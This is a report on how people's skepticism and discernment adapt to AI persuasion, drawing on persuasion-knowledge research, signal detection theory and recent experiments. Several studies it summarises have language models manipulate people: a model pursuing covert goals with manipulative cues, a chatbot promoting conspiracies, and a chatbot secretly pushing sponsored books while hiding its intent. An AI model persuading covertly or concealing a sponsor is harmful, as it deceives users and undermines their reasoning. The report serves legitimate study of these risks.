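# How people's skepticism adapts as machine persuasion grows

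## What it means for an audience to adapt

Machine persuasion is the use of AI-generated text or conversation to try to change what people believe or do. It includes a chatbot arguing for a tax policy, an automated fundraiser asking for a donation, and a scam email written by a language model. People have always had some protection against human persuaders. They skip advertisements, distrust salesmen, argue back, and remember tricks that have fooled them before. Researchers in marketing, the psychology of judgement and computer security study whether these habits also work against machines, and whether people learn new ones quickly enough. Lately, researchers have also run experiments in which AI systems try to persuade real people.

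An audience can become much more skeptical without becoming any more discerning, which makes it hard to say what counts as successful adaptation. Skepticism is a general readiness to doubt or reject a message, whether or not the message deserves it. Discernment is the ability to reject misleading messages while still accepting sound ones. Suppose a certain kind of scam message used to fool four readers in ten and now fools two in ten. Readers may have become better at telling scams from honest messages. The same drop could also occur because they have become warier of everything, including genuine fraud alerts from their bank and reminders from their clinic.

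### Persuasion and manipulation

An adapted audience should still change its mind when it hears a good argument, so it needs to distinguish the messages it should reject from those it should consider. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion by AI systems from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They admit that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body, perhaps in the same session.

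Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation either. One popular account treats it as hidden influence, which fits subliminal cues and deception. But nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, and most people would still call them manipulative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. Rival accounts treat manipulation as trickery or as pressure, and some philosophers doubt that one definition can cover every case. This report's working definition is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. This definition fits open guilt trips poorly, but it covers what most people would want a defence against.

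Recognising manipulation is different from resisting it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. The model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a covert goal in each conversation. In one condition the researchers told it to use specific manipulative cues, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. They then counted the cues and measured how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The number of cues did not consistently predict the amount of change. If this finding holds up, an audience could learn to recognise every cue on the researchers' list and still be about as easy to influence as before.

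### Where a message can fail

A persuasive message can fail at several points. The recipient may never attend to it. She may recognise the tactic, or recognise the source and discount whatever comes from it. She may weigh the content and argue against it. Even if the message persuades her, she may later find out that it was wrong.

Most of these stages come from older research on human persuaders. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) reviewed that research in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* and listed avoidance first, as the most passive strategy. For example, television viewers change channel, shoppers cross the street to avoid a salesperson, and web users look away from banner advertisements. They listed contesting next, in which people attack a message's content, its source, or the tactic behind it. Contesting the tactic draws on persuasion knowledge, which is what a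 person believes about persuaders' motives and tactics and about how to cope with them.

The stages differ in how much effort they take. Contesting the source is easy, because the person only has to consider who is speaking, while contesting the content means finding the flaw in the argument. Easy defences are also indiscriminate. Someone who rejects everything a political opponent says will avoid the lies but also miss the good points, which is skepticism in the sense above.

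Fransen and colleagues describe two further clusters of resistance that have little to do with whether a message is true. In biased processing, people play down unwelcome information. For example, a smoker who hears about lung cancer recalls that it doesn't run in his family. In what the review calls empowerment, people rehearse the reasons for the view they already hold, or think of friends who share it, without answering the new argument. Both can be very effective at stopping persuasion, but they don't help a person judge the message, so a fall in persuasion is weak evidence that an audience has adapted well.

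The final stage, finding out afterwards, gets less attention in that literature but may matter a good deal for machine persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The model argued either for or against the theory, and shifted belief substantially in both directions. Participants whose model had promoted the conspiracy rated it more informative and collaborative than the others rated theirs, and they came away with more trust in AI. Nothing during the conversation seems to have put them on guard. A later correction reversed the effect, so finding out afterwards worked where earlier defences had failed, but it depended on someone supplying the correction.

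Each of these defences takes time to form. Lag is the time between when a persuasive tactic appears and when most of its audience resists it. The length of the lag matters relative to how long the tactic stays in use. If an audience needs two years to learn a tactic and persuaders change tactics every year, the audience will keep learning but will always be defending against tactics that persuaders have already dropped. For some tactics the lag could last forever, because people who never find out that a message misled them can't learn from it.

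### Measuring doubt and discernment separately

Signal detection theory is a standard tool in psychology for separating the two kinds of change. Psychologists developed it to study the senses, using tasks such as having a listener say whether a faint tone had sounded. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short introduction to the theory for research on sustained attention, and the same reasoning applies to messages.

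Messages can be placed on a line from least to most suspicious-looking. Misleading messages look more suspicious on average than honest ones, but the two groups overlap because some scams are polished and some honest emails are clumsy. They can be plotted as two overlapping bell curves. The reader picks a cut-off on the line and flags any message that looks more suspicious than that.

Two quantities describe the reader. Sensitivity (d′) measures discernment and is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves, in units of their standard deviation. The criterion (c) measures skepticism and is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. The lower the cut-off, the less evidence the reader needs before calling a message suspect.

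Nobody can observe the bells directly, but two shares are enough to recover both quantities. Let H be the share of misleading messages that the reader flags and F the share of sound messages that she flags by mistake. The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

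We can derive the formulas from the picture by setting the midpoint at zero. The sound messages then centre on −d′/2 and the misleading ones on +d′/2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The share of misleading messages beyond the cut-off c gives z(H) = d′/2 − c, and the share of sound messages beyond it gives z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′ = z(H) − z(F), and adding them gives c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

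A hypothetical reader at first flags 60% of misleading messages and 40% of sound ones. After a year of news stories about AI scams, she flags 80% of the misleading messages, but also 63% of the sound ones. The table compares her with a second reader who reached the same 80% without flagging more of the sound messages. The last row shows the number of correct decisions on 100 misleading and 100 sound messages.

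| | Before | More suspicious | More discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading messages flagged (H) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sound messages flagged (F) | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.09 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −0.59 | −0.29 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 120 | 117 | 140 |

The first reader's d′ has stayed near 0.51 while her c has moved from 0 to about −0.59. She doubts more messages but is no better at telling misleading ones from the rest, and when the two kinds are equally common she makes slightly more mistakes than before. If an experiment showed people only misleading messages, both readers would appear to have improved equally. Skinner and Giesbrecht make the same complaint about their own field, where researchers often report only the detection rate and attribute any change in it to attention.

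Studies define a hit differently, and the sign of c depends on the definition. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026) count judging a true headline to be true as a hit, so a positive c means doubt, whereas under the definitions above doubt makes c negative.

Their results also show why skepticism is a poor substitute for discernment. They asked 634 people at Chilean universities to judge 32 headlines about COVID-19, half true and half false, and used a questionnaire to measure "naïve skepticism", the habit of rejecting official sources without examining the evidence. People who scored higher were worse at telling true headlines from false ones and believed more of the false ones. This is a correlation in a mostly student sample, but it goes against the idea that a doubting temperament protects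 people by itself.

A much larger body of evidence shows the two quantities moving separately. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. People told the two apart fairly well. The average ratings differed by 1.12 standard deviations, and people erred somewhat towards doubting true stories. When a story favoured the other political side, participants became much more skeptical of it, by 0.78 standard deviations, while their discernment showed no significant change. Partisanship, in other words, moved the cut-off and left the bells roughly where they were. (The pooled figures rest on average ratings, so they are cousins of d′ and c. The main results held when Pfänder and Altay computed the proper measures for the studies that had shared raw data.)

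### What the defences now face

Until recently, one could argue that machine persuasion gave audiences nothing new to adapt to. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments that directly compared language models with human communicators. Seven studies with 17,422 participants met its criteria. The pooled difference was close to parity, at 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093). Results varied considerably between studies, and many of the studies were already dated. The literature search ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven of the comparisons, participants read one fixed message instead of having a conversation.

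The newer evidence looks quite different. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first posted June 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and the researchers instructed them to persuade by supplying information, which had worked best in earlier research.

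The human debaters were well prepared, and all had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. They chose the topics and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The figures below are percentage points on the rating scale.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift against control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
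| 87 top performers from a 1,154-person persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 7 days' notice, after a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |

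Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two studies, because an average can hide an unusually persuasive individual. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased giving by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI by 21.3%, more than three times as much. A pound is a small amount, and participants had only just received it, but the result shows that the AI's advantage isn't limited to answers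 on a rating scale.

The AI seems to have won mostly because it supplied more information faster. A debater wrote about 54 words per reply and took around 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims in an average conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That is a correlation across a few group averages, so the experiment that limited the AI is firmer evidence, but it changed length and speed together, so their effects can't be separated.

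This mechanism complicates the distinction between persuasion and manipulation. Supplying facts is a standard example of rational persuasion because the listener can check each one, but in practice participants did not, or could not, check much. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive effect. In signal-detection terms, this is roughly what one would expect if people's sensitivity to false claims during a conversation were close to zero. These results contrast sharply with those of the news studies, plausibly because false headlines are often recognizably sensational or slanted, whereas a wrong statistic among thirty correct ones looks just like the rest.

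The 2026 experiments used newer models, but they also used live conversation throughout and a strategy that earlier research had already identified as the best. The gap between the two sets of results is therefore not a clean measure of how much the models improved in a year. The cause of the gap hardly matters to the audience, because anyone trying to persuade them can use the same combination.

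The experimental setting removed some defences. The researchers paid participants to hold the conversation, which made the message hard to ignore. They did not say whether the partner was a person or a machine, so nobody could discount a source they knew to be artificial. Participants could still recognise the tactic, but it was giving relevant information, which few people would consider a trick. They could also argue back, although Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that long, rapid messages left little opportunity for it. Their follow-up only partly supports this suspicion, because opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, yet the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans'.

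When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A single conversation therefore has only a small lasting effect. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's advantage has so far not appeared outside the laboratory. Whether it does may depend on how often people can be drawn into further conversations.

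## How people learn to recognise persuasion tactics

In the debate experiments, the AI mostly supplied facts, which few people think of as a tactic. People have to learn what counts as a tactic, and the standard account of how they learn this comes from marketing research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) complained that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuasion.

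### Three kinds of knowledge and a change of meaning

Suppose a roofer knocks on a woman's door and says he noticed some loose tiles while working across the street. She knows something about the topic, such as how old her roof is and what a repair costs. She knows something about the persuader, such as how he earns his money and whether her neighbours have used him. She also knows something about persuasion, such as how salesmen open a conversation and why alarmed people agree quickly.

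People can substitute one of these kinds of knowledge for another. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, a summary of the article, people rely more on persuasion knowledge when they know little about the topic, as with a new kind of product. A voter discussing an unfamiliar housing policy with a chatbot presumably does the same.

Suppose a neighbour then tells the woman that this roofer has noticed loose tiles on every house in the street. What she took for a friendly warning now looks like a sales pitch. Friestad and Wright called this a change of meaning. It happens when a person first sees a familiar move as a tactic, and it alters how she responds to that move from then on. An omission can change meaning too. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, give the example of a restaurant listing with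 no hygiene grade. A diner may take the missing grade for a glitch, but if she knows why a restaurant might leave it out, she will suspect the restaurant of hiding something.

The person then copes, which in the model means doing whatever she can to keep control of the outcome and pursue her own goals. This leaves room for discernment, so the woman can send the roofer away, or she can let him up the ladder and ask for photographs. Gurney and colleagues describe openness as a form of coping that suits a persuader who seems to be helping, and skepticism as one that suits a persuader who puts his own goals first. Most research has tied persuasion knowledge to skepticism, but Isaac and Grayson's *Beyond Skepticism* (2017) reports four studies in which drawing on persuasion knowledge led people to find a persuader more credible.

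### Growing up with advertising

Fransen and colleagues note that persuasion knowledge grows with age and exposure to marketing, though even young children have some. Children understand selling intent (someone wants me to buy this) earlier than persuasive intent (someone wants to change what I think or feel). In *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*, children's understanding of selling intent played a part in how a sponsored video affected them, but their understanding of persuasive intent did not. A chatbot that argues for a housing policy isn't selling anything, so people need to understand persuasive intent, the harder of the two ideas, to recognise what it is doing.

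In *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents' advertising literacy*, full disclosure of a sponsor helped 15- to 18-year-olds recognise the advertising but did not change their attitudes or purchase intentions. This gives some reason to doubt that adolescents can resist advertising. Packer, Croker and colleagues (2022) observe in *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* that rules on advertising often assume they can.

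People can learn to recognise a tactic without falling for it first. In a second article, *Persuasion Knowledge*, Friestad and Wright (1995) compared what lay people and consumer researchers believe about how television advertising works. The two groups shared many basic beliefs, which suggests that a culture shares folk knowledge about persuasion. Parents, journalists and comedians can pass it on. This should considerably shorten the lag before people recognise a new tactic, because one victim's story can warn thousands who have never met it.

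For knowledge of a persuasion tactic to spread, somebody has to notice the tactic first, and other people have to be able to match their own experience to the description. This is easier with television advertising because millions of people see the same advert and can talk about it. A chatbot writes a new conversation for each person. Folk knowledge about chatbots in general could still form, but knowledge of particular tactics would probably form more slowly because no two users see them in the same words.

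### Why people fail to use what they know

Knowing about a tactic does not guarantee that a person will think of it at the right moment. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) ran several experiments on how people judge a salesperson. Some participants judged as the target, the customer dealing with the salesperson, and others as observers. The target is mentally busy because she has to keep up the conversation and think about the purchase, while an observer only has to watch.

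Campbell and Kirmani varied how readily a selling motive came to mind, mainly by changing the timing of a compliment, according to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*. Flattery has an obvious purpose before a purchase, but not after the customer has already bought something.

When the motive was obvious, both targets and observers used their persuasion knowledge and doubted the salesperson's sincerity. When it was less obvious, the observers still doubted her, but the busy targets rated her as more sincere than the observers did. In Campbell and Kirmani's explanation, a person first forms an automatic impression ("she seems nice") and then corrects it for possible motives, which takes effort that a busy person may not have to spare. A reminder of persuasive motives, even one unrelated to the sale, made busy targets more suspicious. Reminders of tactics in general did not have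 the same effect, so thinking about why someone is speaking seems to matter more than remembering a list of tricks.

The observers' suspicion was not necessarily correct. In *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, Main (2004) found that people who imagined a compliment before a purchase adjusted accurately for the ulterior motive, while those who imagined one afterwards were more negative than the situation warranted. Customers in a real shop were even less likely to take the timing into account and mostly reacted to whether they had been flattered at all. The University of British Columbia reported similar results from 102 students who bought sunglasses and distrusted a clerk's compliments even after the sale. These findings are compatible with Campbell and Kirmani's, because a shopper can be less suspicious than a bystander and still be too suspicious. Campbell and Kirmani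 compared targets with observers, while Main compared early flattery with late flattery.

A persuasion tactic may still influence people who recognise it. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* describes research in which people discounted a compliment with an obvious motive but still had a favourable gut reaction alongside their more critical judgement.

### How much recognition changes

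These experiments cover a few situations, mostly involving flattery. Eisend and Tarrahi's *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021) is a meta-analysis of the effects of persuasion knowledge across the field. In most results, as expected, more persuasion knowledge led to more coping and less favourable views of what marketers do, but the results varied considerably from study to study.

The effect sizes are clearest for sponsored content, which is advertising in the form of ordinary media, such as a paid mention in a blog. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers with 57 data sets and 278,791 respondents. It compared people who saw a disclosure (a notice identifying the content as advertising) with people who did not, and expressed each effect as a correlation. The last column below converts the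 correlations into standard deviations with the formula 2r/√(1 − r²), which assumes groups of equal size.

| Outcome | Correlation with disclosure (r) | Approximate difference |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Understanding its persuasive intent | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Resistance, such as critical thoughts | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Credibility | −0.13 | −0.27 |
| Attitude to the brand | −0.11 | −0.22 |
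| Intention to buy or act (not significant) | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Disclosures changed what people knew more than twice as much as they changed attitudes to the brand, and had no detectable effect on what people intended to do. Part of the reason may be that an effect that passes through several steps shrinks at each one. Disclosure has a correlation of 0.26 with understanding, and understanding has a correlation of −0.30 with attitude to the brand. The product is about −0.08, close to the total indirect effect that Eisend and colleagues estimated.

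They also found that people who recognised the content as advertising remembered the brand better and liked it no less, while people who understood that someone was trying to influence them liked the brand less but remembered it no better. These estimates come from a path model, which fits an assumed causal order to pooled correlations. Some of the links rest on only three or four correlations, and people who already disliked a brand may have been quicker to see an ulterior motive. If the pattern is right, telling people that something is an advert could help the advertiser, because they would remember the brand better without liking it less.

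Disclosures that mentioned the intent to persuade had a correlation of 0.45 with understanding, compared with 0.20 for other disclosures. The correlation between disclosures and recognition was 0.30 among adults but only 0.02 among children and adolescents.

Eisend and colleagues had reasoned that as disclosures became common, people might respond to them more skilfully, or might habituate, responding less with repetition. Over the years, the effect of disclosures on persuasion knowledge stayed stable, while the damage to the brand shrank. It seems that audiences still learned from disclosures that they were seeing advertising, but minded it less. Such tolerance may be sensible towards a harmless advert, but it means that resistance can decline even while persuasion knowledge holds steady.

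### Whether more advertising teaches people more

People learn about persuasion partly by being exposed to it. In *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, Eisend and Tarrahi (2022) used 162 data sets from 140 papers to examine how persuasion knowledge varied with advertising spending. Persuasion knowledge rose with spending up to a certain level, then fell.

Eisend and Tarrahi describe marketers' activity as a major source of information that helps people learn about persuasion and practise their responses. Viewers can compare each new campaign with the last, and other people can warn them about it.

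The falling side is harder to explain. Eisend and Tarrahi note that marketers' activity could in theory hinder learning as well as support it, and the research above suggests several ways this could happen. People who see advertising everywhere may get used to it and stop examining it. Seeing more messages in a day may also leave them less capacity to think about the motive behind each one, as with Campbell and Kirmani's busy targets. Marketers with larger budgets may also buy different advertising, including paid posts and product placements that look less like adverts, in which case persuasion knowledge would fall because the tactics had become harder to recognise.

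Whether a reminder would help depends on which explanation is right. If people have habituated or are short of attention, they still know how to recognise the tactics, and a well-timed reminder might bring that knowledge to mind. If the advertising has become better disguised, a reminder will do little unless it also tells people what to look for.

We can't tell from a correlation across studies which explanation is right, or even whether advertising spending is the cause. Nobody randomly assigned populations to see more advertising, and studies from places with heavy advertising may also differ in their participants' age and education, in local disclosure rules, and in the products and questionnaires the researchers chose. A pattern across studies also may not hold for individuals over time. Each person's knowledge could keep growing with exposure even though the average was lower in the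 places with the most advertising.

The downturn also needs careful interpretation. Researchers usually look for an inverted U by fitting a quadratic curve, one with a squared term, which can turn down even when the data merely level off. Suppose persuasion knowledge at spending levels 1 to 5 is 1.0, 2.0, 2.6, 2.9 and 3.0. The best-fitting quadratic peaks at a spending level of about 4.6 and then declines, even though knowledge never falls. Showing a real decline would require enough studies beyond the peak for the drop to be visible without the curve. It is safer to interpret an inverted U as a sign that the gains from more advertising run out than as a sign that more advertising eventually makes people less knowledgeable.

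The data don't support the conclusion that the growing volume of machine messages has put audiences on the falling side of the curve, or soon will. Spending is a poor guide to that volume because each message costs so little that the number could grow tenfold without much change in anyone's budget. A turning point measured in advertising money also can't be converted into a number of chatbot conversations. In addition, the outcome measured is persuasion knowledge, which is not the same as discernment.

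Even so, the study weakens the optimistic argument that audiences will learn to handle machine persuasion just by seeing so much of it. People have had decades to learn about advertising, mostly in forms they could identify, yet more exposure did not reliably go with more knowledge.

### When the tactic is information

Persuasion knowledge protects people only if they notice that someone is trying to persuade them, recognise the tactic, and have attention to spare. An AI that persuades mainly with relevant facts makes all three harder.

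The persuader is often hard to see. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to keep from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Among participants who used a search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one, close to chance. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that listed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored titles, the share was 61.2%.

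Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias, but those who did identified the books it was promoting with 80.1% accuracy. People had more trouble suspecting persuasion than identifying what was being promoted. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, the share who noticed bias fell to 14.6%, but the chatbot also became less persuasive, with the share who chose a sponsored book falling to 40.7%. The experiment shows hidden influence more clearly than it shows harm, because the stakes were low and participants who had talked to a persuading chatbot were about as willing as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead.

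Persuasion may sometimes have no hidden sponsor. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) audited five language models in everyday conversations where a user wants information or advice. They use the title phrase for persuasive strategies that appear even when the situation doesn't necessarily call for persuasion. A person who asks "what does it want from me?" may find no answer and conclude that the advice is neutral.

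Conversation can also make people warier. In the experiments by Gurney and colleagues, participants who learned about a restaurant through a conversation responded more critically to its missing hygiene grade, and were more likely to remember that it was missing, than those who saw a web listing. This was also true when the other party was Google's voice assistant. But diners know to look for a hygiene grade, whereas someone who hears dozens of claims about an unfamiliar policy doesn't know what information should be there.

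A persuader can turn an information-heavy message into a tactic by selecting which facts to include. Each fact may be true and relevant, but the message may leave out everything on the other side. People can apparently learn to recognise this, at least for the length of one conversation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a language model instructed to shift their views. Some participants first read a short warning that people can prompt such models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively.

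The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The first experiment used GPT-4.1 on housing policy, with either factual or emotional appeals. The second used Grok 4.5 on 15 questions, and also telling some participants which side the model would argue made no significant difference. The warning's effect didn't vary detectably between topics or between factual and emotional appeals, though estimates for the individual groups were imprecise. The results fit Campbell and Kirmani's finding that people become suspicious when a motive comes to mind, and suggest that the motive need not be very specific.

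Salvi and colleagues also tried a warning, with much less success. They told some participants that the chatbot would promote certain products and labelled those products "Sponsored". Of these participants, 55.5% chose a sponsored product, which was not significantly below the 61.2% among people who had no warning. Measured from the 20% expected by chance, the reduction is about 14%, compared with 48% for Orchinik and Rand. The difference may come from the wording, since Orchinik and Rand's warning explained a motive and a method, while "Sponsored" only names a category. The task may also matter, because people may be less inclined to resist a nudge when choosing a novel than when defending their view on family values.

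Recognising a tactic also requires attention, and a person in a live conversation with an AI resembles the busy target more than the observer. She has to read a reply of several hundred words, follow its argument and write an answer, which leaves her less attention for wondering why the AI chose those facts. A warning can help, as Campbell and Kirmani's reminders did, by bringing the motive to mind before the conversation uses up her attention. But it doesn't give her the missing facts or show her which claims are unsound, so the easiest response is to discount everything the AI tells her by about the same amount. Orchinik and Rand did not compare accurate with misleading AI persuaders, so their halved effect could reflect this uniform discounting. They found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which suggests that the doubt stayed within the conversation, but they say that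 distinguishing discernment from general skepticism needs further research.

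## How attention screens messages before they are weighed

Participants in the persuasion experiments described so far had agreed to read what the persuader wrote. Outside the laboratory, people delete the email, scroll past the post or leave the text unanswered, often before forming any opinion of the argument. Ignoring a message works even against tactics that nobody has learned to recognise. But people decide what to ignore by how a message looks and how often they have seen others like it, which tells them little about whether it is true, so they can overlook a warning along with the spam. They also get worse at catching the rare dangerous email after a long stretch of harmless ones.

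### Receiving a message and accepting it

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller treated persuasion as two steps. A person has to receive a message before she can accept or reject it. The effect of a campaign on a whole population is then a product:

average effect = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

If a conversation raises support for a policy by 10 percentage points, but only one person in a hundred agrees to have it, support in the population rises by 0.1 points. An advertisement that reaches everyone and wins over one viewer in a thousand has the same effect. In an experiment that pays people to chat, every participant has the conversation, so the experiment measures only how much the conversation changes their views, not how many people would agree to have it without being paid.

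Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate both terms. They began with two survey experiments on 10,417 participants. In the first, some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. The chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35, and about 0.2 points of each effect remained five weeks later. The second experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot again had no advantage, and the advertisements did slightly better on one of the two pooled measures.

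Chen and colleagues then ran advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot, first for nothing and then for a $1 reward. They also priced the same conversation on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and compared all three costs with that of YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. They started with the first experiment's lasting effect of 5 percentage points for both the chatbot and the video, then cut the video's effect to 1% of that because viewers at home aren't told to pay attention. The cost per persuaded voter is the cost per contact divided by the effect, so for YouTube it is $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100.

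| How the campaign gets attention | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Meta advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| The same with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends almost entirely on the 1% figure, which was the lowest guess among 12 academics and campaign practitioners whom Chen and colleagues surveyed. The median guess was 14%, at which the YouTube advertisement would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues did not reduce the chatbot's effect, even though the Prolific participants engaged with it more than the people who came from Meta did. They acknowledge both assumptions. The dollar figures are best read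 as a demonstration of the method.

Their evidence on scale is firmer. The Meta advertisement with the $1 reward reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, a rate of 0.9%. Multiplying that rate by the 5-point effect gives 0.044 points per person reached, slightly less than the 0.05 points they assumed for a YouTube advertisement. Low uptake therefore cancelled the chatbot's assumed hundredfold advantage in persuading people. Prolific recruits people more cheaply, but it has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 votes.

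Newer models have probably raised the effect on each listener, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI now persuades better than expert humans once a conversation is under way. Even if that effect doubled, the Meta advertisement would yield only about 0.09 points per person reached.

### How many people will talk politics with a bot

Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections gave language models approved material and had them text with voters, in some cases to change their minds. One system can hold thousands of conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Candidates had mixed feelings about the technology. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia, used it but described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

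Tadepalli cites one campaign's results from the same CBS News report. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand people targeted. It isn't clear how much AI contributed to the low response rate, because people also ignore political texts from humans and the figure has no comparison group. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the texting industry said AI would revolutionise campaigning, while others said political texts are a limited and annoying tool whoever writes them.

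Some of the refusal comes from a general dislike of political talk. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), which surveyed people in the US and the UK, found that those who tend to avoid political conversations were less willing to take part in campaign outreach. This pattern did not change significantly when AI handled the outreach.

People sometimes start these conversations themselves. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) describes a survey of 5,273 US adults, taken about two weeks before the vote, in which 8% said they were using chatbots for this purpose.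 About half of adults use chatbots for something. Both headlines are correct, since 8% of American adults is around 20 million people.

People who ask chatbots about politics matter more than their numbers suggest. A voter who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure has already given it her attention, and she may have come to rely on an assistant she chose. But such conversations are a small part of chatbot use. In one week in September 2026, 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01%, and conversations about politics, public policy and social issues in the broadest sense made up about 5.75%.

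### Whether the effects are missing or unmeasured

Tadepalli argues from this kind of evidence that if the laboratory results carried over, somebody should have seen the effects by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use AI that out-argues experts.

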